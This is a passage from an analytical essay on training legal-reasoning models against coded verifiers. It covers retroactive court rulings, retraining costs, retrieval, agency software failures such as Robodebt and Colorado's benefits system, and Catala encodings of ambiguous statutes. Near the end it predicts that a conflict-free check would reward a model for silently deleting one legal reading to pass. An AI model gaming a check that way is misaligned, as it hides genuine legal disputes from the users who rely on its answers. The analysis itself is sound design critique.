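Researchers could run the missing experiment by training a model with reading A as the gold answer, putting a ruling for reading B in the prompt, and counting how often the model follows the ruling. Using an invented statute and ruling would prevent the model from recalling the result.

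### Why a ruling reaches back further than an amendment

Whichever method a developer uses, the new rule has to apply to the right cases. A dispute between a company and two of its garage mechanics illustrates why the date of the change isn't enough to identify those cases.

Roadway Express fired the mechanics in 1986, and they sued under a civil rights law of 1866 that protects everyone's right to "make and enforce contracts" regardless of race. Precedent in their circuit at the time allowed claims over racially discriminatory firings. In 1989, before their trial, the Supreme Court read the law more narrowly in *Patterson v. McLean Credit Union*. Congress responded in 1991 by amending the law to expressly cover the termination of contracts.

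The Supreme Court held in 1994 that the 1991 amendment did not apply to the mechanics' case, because Congress had not clearly said that it applied to earlier events. The 1989 reading did apply, although the Court had announced it three years after the mechanics lost their jobs. They could go to trial only on a narrower claim that the company had punished them for trying to enforce their contract.

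In a footnote to *Rivers v. Roadway Express, Inc.* (1994), Justice Stevens wrote that Congress can choose when a new statute takes effect, but a court that interprets a statute is explaining "what the statute has meant continuously since the date when it became law". In the Court's view, *Patterson* had therefore shown that the appeals courts had been misreading the law all along, rather than changing the law in the mechanics' circuit.

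Suppose a coder had handled these events by switching rules on the date of each change. The encoding would give the wrong answer for the mechanics:

| Date of dismissal | Can the worker sue over the dismissal itself? Rules switched by date | According to *Rivers* |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Yes | No |
| 1990 | No | No |
| 1992 | Yes | Yes |

An amendment can also apply retroactively if Congress says so clearly. An earlier version of the 1991 law would have applied to pending cases, but the President vetoed it. A new reading doesn't normally reopen closed cases.

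A coder can handle an ordinary amendment by adding a rule for later facts and keeping the old gold answers for earlier years. But a ruling may mean that the old gold answers are wrong for every year, as in Bittner's case.

*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) distinguishes statutory time, which tracks changes in a statute's text, from interpretive time, which tracks changes in its authoritative meaning. It suggests recording a binding decision as an event that changes a provision's interpretation but not its words. This is a useful way to store the history, provided the program can also apply the later interpretation to earlier facts.

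The difference also limits a simple way to deal with outdated test questions. *PoliLegalLM* (2026), which presents a Chinese legal model, reports that some answers in the benchmark LawBench had gone out of date because provisions had changed since September 2023. It removes questions with clear labelling errors but otherwise keeps the old answers and adds that date to the prompts. This works when the legislature has changed the text. But if a court has rejected the old reading, the dated answer records only what people believed the law meant then, and someone with an unresolved claim from that period needs the court's new reading.

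### Correcting the gold answers after a reversal

The dredge case mentioned at the start is a good example of how much else may need to change. In July 1993, Willard Stewart, an engineer on the dredge *Super Scoop*, was seriously injured in Boston Harbor while repairing a barge's engine. The Jones Act, a federal law, lets a seaman sue his employer for negligence, but Stewart could count as a seaman only if the dredge was a vessel.

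In 1992 the First Circuit decided that workers on a float whose main business wasn't navigation or commerce were seamen only while it was actually moving. Stewart worked on the *Super Scoop*, which dug a trench and moved 30 to 50 feet every couple of hours, but it was idle when he was hurt. In 2000 the court considered itself bound by its precedent and ruled against him. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed without a dissent in *Stewart v. Dutra Construction Co* (2005). It relied on an 1873 definition of a vessel as any watercraft "used, or capable of being used, as a means of transportation on water".

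Roughly, the encoding would have to change like this:

```
Before:  vessel = main_purpose_is_navigation_or_commerce
                  or moving_when_injured

After:   vessel = usable_for_transport_on_water
                  and not permanently_moored
```

Heydari and Leowald cite this case as a standard example of precedent settling an open question, and note its reversal in brackets. The reversal is a problem for their argument that more of the law becomes suitable for formal checking as courts decide more cases, because an answer that looks settled can still turn out wrong. The winning reading wasn't new. The Supreme Court listed decisions since 1884 that treated dredges as vessels, including one by the First Circuit itself in 1919.

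A programmer can find the affected training questions by running the old and new programs on every stored set of facts and listing the questions where the results differ. This will miss questions where someone entered "vessel: no" as an input, since neither program recalculates it. It may also miss questions under other statutes. The 1873 definition applies throughout federal law unless the context indicates otherwise, and when the case returned to the First Circuit, Selya (2005), in *Stewart v. Dutra Construction Company, Inc*, applied the ruling to the Jones Act although the Supreme Court had discussed a different statute. A lawyer therefore has to look for other provisions that use the word "vessel".

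Calculating new gold answers can be harder than rerunning the program, because questions written for the old rule would state the craft's purpose and whether it was moving, but perhaps not whether it was permanently moored. Someone can make up the missing fact for an invented case but has to go back to the record for a real one.

The coder should also check any material the model imitated before the verifier stage, such as the reference programs in DeonticBench. If that material contains the rejected reading, a coder who repeats only the reward stage will start from a model that has already learned that reading. Updates made by a language model would still need careful checking. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites tests in which language models were given a statute's amending instructions and had to produce the updated text. They got it exactly right for 50% of single amendments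 and 21% of chains of amendments.

### Retraining and looking for leftovers

GRPO can reward the new reading only when the model produces it. If the old training left that reading in 1% of responses, it takes about 13 groups of eight responses, on average, for it to appear. At 0.1% the average is 125 groups, and at 0.01% it is 1,250. Heydari and Leowald would resample a group in which every response fails until it contains some variation, which could take a very long time just after a reversal.

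A trainer could avoid most of this delay by first having the model imitate some correct answers. The trainer could also include the ruling in the prompt while sampling, then train the model to give the same answers without it. Both methods require reliable examples of the new reading.

Some researchers try to avoid retraining by using *model editing*, which changes a model's parameters to insert particular answers. *AUTOLAW* (2025) describes a version for legal scenarios, in which each edit pairs a scenario with its expected answer. An edit should also work when someone rewords the scenario, and it shouldn't undo earlier edits. A court's new reading is harder to insert than a single answer because it has to change results across many scenarios and leave others alone. No one seems to have published a test of model editing on a reading that RLVR had reinforced.

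After either method, a tester should ask about the changed rule in new words, under related statutes, and for events before the ruling. The tester should also read the model's explanations, since a model may give the right answer and still describe the old test. Another check is for overcorrection. After *Stewart*, a model should call a working dredge a vessel, but it should not call a restaurant on a permanently moored barge one.

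Correcting the model's reading of one provision could in principle damage its answers about unrelated ones, much as refusals spread to easy questions in Che and colleagues' experiment. The tester therefore needs to compare the model's answers to a set of settled questions before and after the correction.

Existing benchmarks cover parts of this. *LexKairos* (2026) tests whether a model knows when a version of a statute took effect and whether it was in force at a given time. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) includes official corrections to a text and later laws that implicitly replace earlier ones. These tasks test knowledge of changes in legal texts, so a model could do well on them and still apply a reading that a court has rejected.

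### What replacing one reading might cost

Heydari and Leowald give no cost figures for their pipeline, so this estimate rests on assumptions. Suppose a company has 50,000 training questions, of which 1,000 may involve the provision and 300 lack a fact that the new rule needs. It pays lawyers and programmers $150 an hour and trains a mid-sized open model on graphics processors (GPUs) rented at $3 an hour each.

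This estimate assumes the company retrains the model on the 1,000 possibly affected questions and 4,000 others, which should help protect the rest of the model's knowledge. Three passes through the questions, with eight responses per question in each pass and 2,000 tokens per response, require 240 million tokens. If each GPU generates 1,000 tokens a second, generation takes about 67 GPU-hours. If updating the model takes twice as long as generation, the total is 200 GPU-hours.

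| Step | Assumed work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change the encoding and its tests | 30 hours | $4,500 |
| Find the affected questions | 1,000 questions at 3 minutes each | $7,500 |
| Add missing facts and regenerate answers | 300 questions at 10 minutes each | $7,500 |
| Retrain | 200 GPU-hours | $600 |
| Test for leftovers and damage | 60 hours | $9,000 |
| Total | | $29,100 |

On these assumptions, almost all the money pays for people's work. Repeating the reward stage with all 50,000 questions would take 2,000 GPU-hours and cost $6,000, bringing the total to $34,500. If a much larger model made computing cost 100 times as much per token, computing would become the main expense, at $60,000 for the limited run and $600,000 for the full one.

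The estimate depends on how thoroughly the first training suppressed the new reading. The limited run produces 24,000 responses to the 1,000 possibly affected questions. If 1% of those responses initially use the new reading, there are about 240 examples to reward, but at 0.01% there would be only two or three. With so few, the company would need to add an imitation stage, and someone would have to write or check the examples for it. The table also leaves out the wrong answers that users receive before the new model is ready.

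### Looking the law up instead

A developer may be able to supply the current law when a user asks a question, without changing the model. In *retrieval*, a separate program searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages into the prompt. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, compared retrieval with web search and with models answering from memory.

They used 312 questions about German statutes whose answers depend on which version applies. In one, a tenant objects to a termination notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law no longer requires a signed letter, but it would have failed before 1 January. Prior and colleagues' retrieval system extracts the date from the question and searches only the provisions in force on that date. They tested two ways of choosing among those provisions, so some entries below are ranges.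 The table gives the share of questions for which the model reached a fully correct outcome:

| Type of question and model | From memory | With web search | With dated statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law amended after training, ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Law amended after training, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| Older version applies, ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Older version applies, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
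| Older version applies, DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

Retrieval with dated statutes worked best throughout, although DeepSeek improved much less than the others. The scores from memory need some care because many questions had a yes/no answer that a model could guess, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 of the 115 questions about recent amendments because the prompt told it to refuse if it lacked information. On those 115 questions, neither model ever gave fully correct reasoning from memory. With dated statutes, their reasoning was fully correct about half the time, so they often reached the right result without a completely sound explanation.

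These are good results for amendments, but the same date filter would fail after a court ruling. For Stewart's accident in 1993, a system that retrieved only legal sources in force at that date would find the First Circuit's 1992 precedent and miss the Supreme Court's 2005 decision. Retrieving the statute wouldn't correct the error, since its words hadn't changed. For rulings, a retrieval system needs to find the version of the statute that governs the facts, then select the latest binding interpretation of that version.

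It also has to exclude rejected rulings or label them clearly. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites Ahmed and colleagues (2026), who found that outdated documents can make a model abandon a correct answer. Stating when the old evidence stopped applying helped larger models. A developer who puts the 2005 ruling into a prompt should therefore say that it replaced the 1992 precedent, in case the search returns both.

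For a calculation, the model can instead call the corrected encoding and report its result. If changing the program takes 30 hours and testing the connection takes 20, this would cost $7,500, about a quarter of the retraining estimate. The company can also release the correction as soon as the program passes its tests. Retrieval could be cheaper still if it only requires adding the ruling and a short summary, but the model would then have to apply the rule itself.

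A model that calls a program may still apply the old reading, because the model supplies the facts. If one input is "is it a vessel?", a model trained on the 1992 precedent may enter "no", and the corrected code will calculate from that answer. The inputs should instead be whether the craft can carry people or equipment over water and whether it is permanently moored. These still leave some room for the model's judgement, but they separate the facts from the rejected test.

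The company may also be postponing some of the work. If it leaves the old gold answers in its training set, the next model trained on that set will learn the rejected reading too.

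## What happened when government agencies put their readings into software

Government agencies put legal rules into software long before anyone trained a language model to answer legal questions. They have used some of these programs to decide who gets medical care or unemployment benefits, and courts, scholars and official inquiries have examined a few that went wrong. Those cases show how a coder's choice determines what happens to people's claims, and how long a correction can take. They can't show what a model would learn from the same code, because none of the programs supplied a training reward. They are also a poor guide to how often agencies code the law badly, since a program that works well rarely attracts an inquiry.

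### Colorado's extra conditions

In September 2004, Colorado began using the Colorado Benefits Management System to decide who qualified for medical, food and cash assistance. County workers entered a household's details, and the program applied eligibility rules that programmers at a private contractor had coded. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) reports that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system by April 2007.

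One of those rules affected Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. CBMS denied coverage to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying limits on income and assets that neither federal nor state law authorised. Citron objected mainly to the procedure. An agency normally has to publish its proposal and invite comments before adding a condition to a benefit. The programmers had done neither, yet for a patient who lost coverage the effect was the same as a new regulation.

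In *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), Citron and Ryan Calo attribute the erroneous rules in benefits systems more often to mistakes or inattention than to intent. They also report that systems cut or refused benefits without explanation, which makes such errors hard to find. A patient who is refused without a reason can't tell whether she failed a test in the statute or one that a programmer added.

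The 900 rules accumulated over two and a half years, but the total doesn't show how long each one lasted. Advocates for claimants took the state to court over CBMS in 2004, and programmers corrected rules along the way. The system has lasted much longer. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2020), an antipoverty group, described it as technologically out of date when the state bought it. The errors the group listed by 2020 were of a different kind, such as filling in old financial information or the wrong deadline for a reply.

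CBMS was still determining eligibility in December 2025. The consulting firm Deloitte has maintained it since 2018, at a cost of at least $315 million by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025). Under the contract, the state pays for a minimum number of hours whether or not it needs them. County workers may have to go through 80 screens for one moderately complex application, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality's *Colorado Seizes the Moment to Rebuild a People-Centered Benefits System* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly has required a redesigned delivery model by July 2028, when CBMS will be almost 24 years old. The new model must replace the existing systems with modular technology built on open standards.

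### Averaging a year's income in Australia

Colorado's programmers mostly seem to have made mistakes. In Australia, officials chose an unlawful method after government lawyers had warned against it.

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office, however, holds earnings figures that often cover a whole year. The scheme that became known as Robodebt compared the two sets of records and asked people to explain any difference. If someone didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year:

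```
The law:   benefit in a fortnight depends on income in that fortnight
Robodebt:  income in each fortnight = annual income / 26
```

A hypothetical benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly receives $500 in each. Her annual income is $26,000, which the averaging formula treats as $1,000 in every fortnight. That income would entitle her to only $50 a fortnight, so the program calculates a debt of $5,850 that she doesn't owe.

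The program could apply the benefit formula perfectly and still produce this debt, because the error is in the income figure that goes into the formula. Checking the formula against the statute would not have revealed the error, just as it would not reveal that someone had entered a dredge as "vessel: no".

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) traced the proposal to the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits system. In late 2014, lawyers at the department responsible for social security policy advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. Ministers nevertheless approved the scheme in 2015 on the basis that it needed no change in the law, and the automated version began in 2016. Officials had already used averaging by hand on a smaller scale, but automation let them apply it to hundreds of thousands of people and leave those people to disprove the result.

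From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions, held in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, which would have put the question before a higher body, and it kept averaging incomes in other people's cases. Carney's decisions were not public, so lawyers for later claimants couldn't look them up.

The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that the practice was unlawful. Later that month it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt against Deanna Amato was invalid. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at about $1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million of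 that. It agreed to refund the money and pay a further $112 million, including legal costs.

Almost five years passed between the first legal advice and the end of averaging, although a programmer could have removed the formula in an afternoon. Most of the delay occurred because the people who could change the program preferred to keep it, not because the error was hard to detect.

### What reading the code revealed in France

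Lawyers at French agencies write a specification in ordinary language, which is supposed to set out the interpretations needed to turn a statute into a procedure. Programmers then code the specification, often without going back to the statute. For *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) interviewed people who do this work at one prominent administration. The programmers found the specification ambiguous or incomplete and spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. The lawyers also wrote the test cases, and budget limits reduced the number and quality of the tests.

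When someone settles an interpretation in a telephone call, the code may be the only record of it, but researchers can't always get access to the code. For *Rules, Computation and Politics*, Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani wanted to study how France calculates housing benefit, but could not see CRISTAL, the program that calculates it. Instead, they wrote their own simulation from the text of the law and interviewed the ministry officials who draft the housing rules.

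They identified three types of small choice that developers make unnoticed when they translate the law: imprecision, simplification and *invisibilization* (making something disappear from view). They also found that no one they met had an overview of the whole area of law, and that errors in published legal texts are an ordinary part of drafting. These findings give reason to doubt that an official approved every line. If the drafters know only their own part of the rules, a programmer may be the first person who has to make all the parts fit together.

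Without CRISTAL, though, the study can show where a programmer has to choose, but it can't establish what the official program does at each point, how many households a given choice affects, or for how long.

The family benefits case is narrower and easier to check. France pays these benefits according to the number of dependent children, and since a reform in 2015 wealthier households have received less. Article L755-12 of the Social Security Code contains an exception: in overseas territories, the income limit doesn't apply to families with one child. An open-source program called OpenFisca, which supplied the code for the state's online benefits simulator, left the exception out. Roughly, the difference was this:

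```
OpenFisca:  apply the income limit to every family
The law:    apply it unless the family lives overseas and has one child
```

The *Catala* researchers found the omission while coding all 27 relevant articles themselves. They ran test cases through their program and the official simulator, and the results agreed. But the simulator had no option for a child in the care of social services, so they couldn't test that situation. They then read the OpenFisca source code closely, all 365 lines of Python, and noticed that the overseas exception was missing. OpenFisca's maintainers corrected the error after the researchers reported it.

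So comparing results hadn't exposed the error, and the researchers came across it only because another feature was missing. A verifier that relied on the same test cases would also have missed it. The simulator could have given a well-off overseas family with one child too low an estimate, but the study contains no evidence that the payment system made the same mistake. It isn't known how long the exception had been missing.

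### The IRS builds its own filing program

Direct File was a free program that let some US taxpayers prepare and file their federal returns online with the IRS. Smith and Zucker recount in *Reviving Direct File* that it launched in 2024 and ran for two years before the Trump administration ended it. Han and colleagues cite a Treasury inspector's figures that it took more than two years and $16 million to build. Nobody has shown that it computed tax unlawfully, but it belongs with the other cases because the IRS published most of the code, so outsiders can see choices that an agency's forms usually hide.

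The IRS and the tax scholar Sarah Lawsky describe the Direct File code differently. In the notes published with it, the IRS's *Direct File* team says the program interprets the Internal Revenue Code in plain-language questions, developed in close collaboration with the agency's Office of Chief Counsel. Lawsky argues in *Direct File as Formalization* that the program encodes tax forms and informal guidance. In her abstract, in TaxProf Blog's *Pittsburgh Tax Review Symposium* (2026), she calls the program an extraordinary accomplishment but says it was built only for preparing returns online.

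The two accounts are compatible if the forms and guidance reflect the statute accurately. Agency lawyers helped write the questions, so Direct File's readings had much better legal support than Colorado's. But those lawyers work for one side in any dispute with a taxpayer, and a reading they approve still has only the legal weight of guidance.

Lawsky had already observed in *Form as Formalization* (2020) that private programs such as TurboTax encode the forms rather than the law, and that the way the entries on a form interact may itself contain judgements about the law. A taxpayer who adds line 3 to line 4 has little reason to wonder whether the statute requires the addition. Direct File's code makes some of these judgements visible, along with administrative choices that the forms leave implicit.

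Lawsky (2024), in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, calls an encoding *rigid* if it is useful mainly for the purpose it was built for, and *flexible* if it can support any task that needs the law in computable form. By her account, Direct File is rigid. Its published notes nevertheless offer the questions, logic and test cases to anyone building products that must interpret US tax law accurately. Someone training a model could use the program to grade answers about how the Code applies to an unusual transaction, a task its builders did not design it for. The published rules also describe the law for tax year 2024, and Congress changed several of them the following year.

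Some critics had argued that the IRS faced a conflict of interest in calculating people's taxes. In *Direct File is open source*, team member alexthemark replies that the team aimed for taxpayers to pay what they owed, "no more, no less", and that readers can now inspect the work. Letting readers inspect the work is a better answer than a promise of good faith, although The Trusted Professional, a newsletter for accountants, notes that the release left out some material, including anything that counts as personally identifiable information. The project may also have a successor. In *Direct File, fact graph, and a new way of building civic technology*, Thomas, Given and Zucker (2026) describe a tool for speeding up a revived Direct File and extending the approach to services other than tax.

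### Unlawful readings, errors and unrecorded choices

The five cases involve different kinds of departure from the law:

| Case | What the code did | How it came to light | How long it lasted | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Added limits for some cancer patients | Denied claims and outside scrutiny | At most 31 months in Citron's count | Mostly coding errors |
| Robodebt | Treated average income as actual income | Lawyers' advice, then tribunal and court cases | About four years in operation | Unlawful reading |
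| French housing benefit | Settled small points the law leaves to the programmer | Researchers simulated the program | Unknown | Unrecorded choices |
| French family benefit simulator | Omitted an overseas exception | Researchers read the source code | Unknown | Coding error |
| Direct File | Followed forms and guidance | The IRS published the code | Two years | Choices implicit in the forms |

Whether software departs from a statute by mistake or as a matter of policy affects how people respond when they learn of it. OpenFisca's maintainers had no reason to defend a missing exception, so an outside report was enough to get it fixed. The Australian government had budgeted for the money that averaging would bring in, and it kept using the method after losing in the tribunal. An error can also become an unlawful policy if officials learn of it and leave it in place.

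Unrecorded choices are harder to notice because they produce plausible amounts that a lawyer could defend. The claimant has no particular reason to complain, and an official who checks the calculation finds that it matches the specification. Of the three, these choices are the most like a gold answer on a contested question. A trainer who copied the French housing rules into a verifier would also copy the programmers' small decisions, and nothing in the code would distinguish them from the law.

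### How people got the code corrected

People affected by an agency's software have several ways to challenge it, but each reaches only part of the problem:

| Route | What it can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal by one claimant | That person's decision | The agency can leave the program alone |
| Lawsuit for many claimants | The practice, and past payments | Takes years, and needs lawyers and evidence |
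| Official inquiry | Public knowledge of who decided what | Usually comes after the harm |
| Inspection of published code | The rule for every later user | Depends on access and on someone looking |
| New legislation or a new system | The rules or the technology as a whole | Slowest and most expensive |

In an individual appeal, a claimant can show that the result is wrong without understanding the program, by putting her payslips before someone with the power to overturn the decision. But the need for efficiency limits how much attention each case gets. Colorado Lawyer's *Colorado Administrative Proceedings and Due Process* (2026) discusses how hard it is to balance efficiency with attention to each case in benefits hearings. Citron worried that hearing officers would trust the computer too readily, and proposed that they explain in detail any reliance on its decision. Robodebt exposed a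 different limit of individual appeals, since Carney did not trust the computer and the program continued anyway.

Lawsuits can challenge the software itself. *New Technologies, Old Rights*, a Yale Law Journal article whose author worked on several such cases, describes lawyers using novel legal theories to argue that barriers created by new technology are unlawful. A claimant who relies on an untested theory may lose even if the software is plainly defective. The claimants in the Australian class action had an advantage because the government had already conceded the main legal point.

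Inspecting the code was the cheapest of these routes, and in the OpenFisca case it corrected the rule without anyone having to prove a loss, but it requires readers who can recognise what is missing. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko tested this on 18 French law students with no programming experience. They showed the students a coded US tax provision in which they had deliberately reversed a "less than or equal to" sign. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said, but only two of the seven had spotted the bug. The researchers found this encouraging after a two-hour introduction, and the students were reading unfamiliar foreign law, but the result is still a poor basis for relying on a lawyer's signature.

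### When the reading reaches people as advice

When an agency refuses a benefit or claims a debt, the person can appeal because the decision has legal effect and someone else can reverse it. A chatbot's answer has no legal effect, so there is nothing to appeal. If a model tells a cancer patient that she earns too much for Medicaid and she doesn't apply, no agency has refused her anything, and no hearing officer will see the extra condition.

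People may still act on the answer. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, gives the example of a benefits calculator whose output people treat as legally accurate when it isn't. He argues that law protects people partly by letting them contest what a rule means in their circumstances. A calculator at least shows users which facts it asked for, while a model that has learned a reading from a verifier can state the conclusion fluently without revealing that its reading was a choice they could contest.

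The existing routes would also catch some wrong readings more often than others. The partner in Florida, where no appeals court has defined a "limited partner", might advise clients but have no say in management. If she relies on a model that learned the limited-liability reading, she will treat herself as exempt from self-employment tax. The IRS can demand the tax if it disagrees, and she can take the dispute to court. If she relies on a model that learned the passive-investor reading, she will pay the tax. The IRS has no reason to object, and she can claim a refund only if she discovers the other reading in time, usually within three years of filing.

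A developer who relied on official disputes to find the model's mistakes would therefore hear mainly about readings that favoured users. Correcting only those would shift the model towards the agency's readings, even if the original encoding had been neutral. The same would happen with benefits, because an agency may challenge someone who claims too much but never hears about someone the model talked out of claiming.

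A wrong reading is also harder to find in a model than in code. Someone looking for the overseas exception in OpenFisca could search 365 lines of code. Nobody can yet read a model's parameters that way, so a tester must already suspect that the exception matters and ask the model about an overseas family with one child. But the verifier used to train the model is ordinary code. If the developer published it with the gold answers and a record of doubtful choices, outsiders could find a wrong reading and test whether the model had learned it. Anyone who reported an error would also need to know when the developer had corrected both the code and the model.

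Refunds are another difficulty. Australia could repay hundreds of thousands of people because it had records of their debts and payments. A developer may have logs of conversations, but these don't show who acted on an answer or what they lost by it, and many users expect the developer not to keep such logs for long. The nearest equivalent would be to tell users who had asked about the provision that the earlier answer was wrong and which deadlines for claims had not yet passed.

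If an agency uses the model to decide claims, people regain the right to appeal. Ho, Martin and colleagues report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that one US state agency claims its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules, which would be remarkable if true. A person whom such a system turned down could still demand a hearing. The agency would then have to justify the decision under the statute, and an official who could find no written rule in the system might have to infer the system's reading of the statute from its decision.

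## Verifiers that represent more than one reading

The agency programs in Colorado, Australia and France each returned a single result, as do nearly all the verifiers built for legal training. A program can also report that the law supports several results, and programmers have built parts of several such designs. No one seems to have used any of them as the reward for training a legal model.

The dispute over foreign account reports is a convenient test for a verifier that represents more than one reading. In June 2022, precedent capped the penalty on Bittner's facts at $50,000 in California, where it applied per report, and at $2.72 million in Texas, where it applied per account. New York had no binding ruling.

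### Values, conflicts and gaps in Catala

Statutes often state a general rule and then add exceptions, sometimes many sections later. Catala, the programming language for law that Heydari and Leowald want to extend, copies this pattern with a *default expression*:

$$\langle e_1, \ldots, e_n \mid j :- c \rangle$$

Here *c* is the result of the general rule, *j* is the condition for applying it, and each *e* is an exception. The program looks at the exceptions first:

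| Exceptions that apply | Condition *j* | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | Not checked | The value of that exception |
| Two or more | Not checked | Conflict |
| None | True | *c* |
| None | False | Empty, meaning a gap |

*CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) uses an invented tax to show how exceptions can conflict. The general rate is 20%, households earning at most $10,000 pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%. A poor household with one child pays 10%. For a poor household with three children, both exceptions apply and neither has priority over the other.

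A gap is a less serious error than a conflict, which stops the whole program. If the expression with the gap is part of a larger one, the larger expression can fall back on its own general rule.

What Catala would return for Bittner depends on how the coder defines a violation:

```
One reading:    violations = defective_reports

Both readings:  exception: violations = defective_reports
                exception: violations = accounts_not_properly_reported

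Neither:        no definition of violations
```

The first version returns $50,000 with no sign of a dispute, the second returns a conflict, and the third leaves a gap. Catala therefore reports this dispute only if the coder already knows about it and codes both readings. The second version also reports a conflict for a taxpayer who left one account off one report, even though that taxpayer faces a maximum of $10,000 on either reading. This happens because Catala treats two applicable exceptions as a conflict even when they give the same value.

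A trainer could reward a model for flagging a question whenever the encoding returns a conflict. The main weakness of this rule is that it would teach the model to call settled law contested when the conflict comes from a coding mistake. According to *Catala*, a conflict indicates either a programmer's error or a fatal flaw in the law. The paper's example concerns profit from selling a home, where a cap of $500,000 replaces the usual $250,000 for some married couples. If the coder forgets to type the keyword `exception` before the higher cap, the program reports a conflict between the two figures, although no lawyer doubts which one applies.

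### A reward for coding the ambiguity away

Heydari and Leowald interpret a value returned by Catala as a determinate legal conclusion, an empty result as a sign of a gap in the statute, and a conflict as a sign of an ambiguity that someone has to resolve by judgement. But their kernel also runs static checks, which examine a program without executing it, and one of their examples is a check that the program is free of conflicts. A translation that faithfully recorded an ambiguity as a conflict would fail that check.

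With Heydari and Leowald's illustrative weights, a program that kept both definitions of "violation" would lose the 0.2 for static checks and score 0.8. If the tests included Bittner's case with a definite figure, the conflict would stop the program, and it would also lose the 0.4 for tests. Heydari and Leowald also propose using the kernel's yes-or-no verdict to set the sign of the reward. If a conflict counted as a "no", the faithful program would score below zero.

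Under GRPO, the size of the penalty again makes no difference. If seven programs score 1 and an eighth keeps the conflict, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 whether it scored 0.8, 0.4 or less. The model can avoid the penalty by deleting either definition, and whether the choice affects its score depends on the tests. If every test taxpayer has one account per report, both readings give the same figures and either deletion scores 1.

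So the reward, as described, would teach the model to write code that removes the ambiguity. This is a prediction from the scoring rule, since Heydari and Leowald have not run the training. They could reply that the conflict check is meant for rules such as German filing deadlines, where exactly one of two starting rules should apply and a conflict would be a mistake. They also want their system to identify points of law that are genuinely contested. Both aims are reasonable, but before the check runs, someone would have to decide which provisions may keep a conflict.

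One repair is for lawyers to list the kinds of facts on which they expect a conflict. A program would then gain marks for conflicts on those facts and lose marks for conflicts elsewhere. Goutagny and colleagues' test generator could help, because it searches for inputs that reach every branch of a Catala program. It produced 186,390 tests for the French housing benefit rules in under seven hours of computing time. The generator can find conflicts only between rules that someone has coded, so it would find none in a program with one definition of "violation".

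Comparing results also leaves a loophole, because a translation into formal logic can lead to the right verdict without being equivalent to the reference translation. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) studies such translations and proposes a trained model that estimates equivalence. This model would help catch a program that drops one reading of a statute, provided that the references used to train it include both.

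### Encodings with the reading, court and date as inputs

Instead of letting two readings collide, a coder can run them side by side. Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, did this in Prolog for section 121 of the Internal Revenue Code, which covers the sale of a home. A couple who have to sell early, for instance because of a new job, may get a reduced exclusion from tax. The statute doesn't make clear whether to reduce the couple's joint $500,000 or each spouse's $250,000. Suppose the husband has met the two-year requirement and the wife has lived there for 12 months:

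```
Each spouse separately:  250,000 + 250,000 * 12/24 = $375,000
Joint cap:               500,000 * 12/24           = $250,000
```

Yadamsuren and colleagues' first program contained only the separate calculation, so it could not detect the inconsistency. They added the joint cap after GPT-5 compared their code with models that Sarah Lawsky had published. Once the program had both readings, it could find where they diverge. When the researchers varied the time since one spouse had last used the exclusion, the two readings gave different results from 1 to 23 months and the same result from 24 months onwards. A verifier could use this boundary to require a model to flag the dispute only for users whose result depends on it.

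A statute can have more than two readings. The statute in Lawsky's model also leaves open the unit of time and how to combine the spouses' periods, and the model varied both. When it used the longer period, the two results were $375,000 and $500,000 if time was measured in years, and $251,027 and $251,370 if it was measured in days. When it used the average of the two periods, the two results were the same.

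*Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes a related tool for handling dates in Catala. Where the law supplies a rounding rule, a coder can set that rule for a single function. Elsewhere, the compiler can call an analysis program that tries to prove that the choice of rounding can't change the result. A successful proof would spare lawyers from reviewing a choice that makes no difference.

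No one seems to have published an encoding that takes the court and the date as inputs as well. On Bittner's facts, it might return:

| Date of the question | Texas | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Both figures | Both figures | Both figures |
| June 2021 | Both figures | $50,000 | Both figures |
| June 2022 | $2.72 million | $50,000 | Both figures |
| June 2023 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

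The date must be that of the question, not of the taxpayer's filing, because the Supreme Court's ruling applied to reports filed before it. A trainer could reward a model for giving the figure or figures in the right cell. For Texas in June 2022, the program should also return the California figure, marked as not binding, because a taxpayer deciding whether to petition the Supreme Court would have needed it.

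The main problem is maintenance, because someone has to record each ruling promptly and identify which courts it binds. The readings also multiply, since a tax return with ten independent two-sided disputes has 1,024 combinations. A program can compute them all, but no user wants to read them, so the verifier would need to reward only those that noticeably change the user's result.

### Accepting any defensible reading

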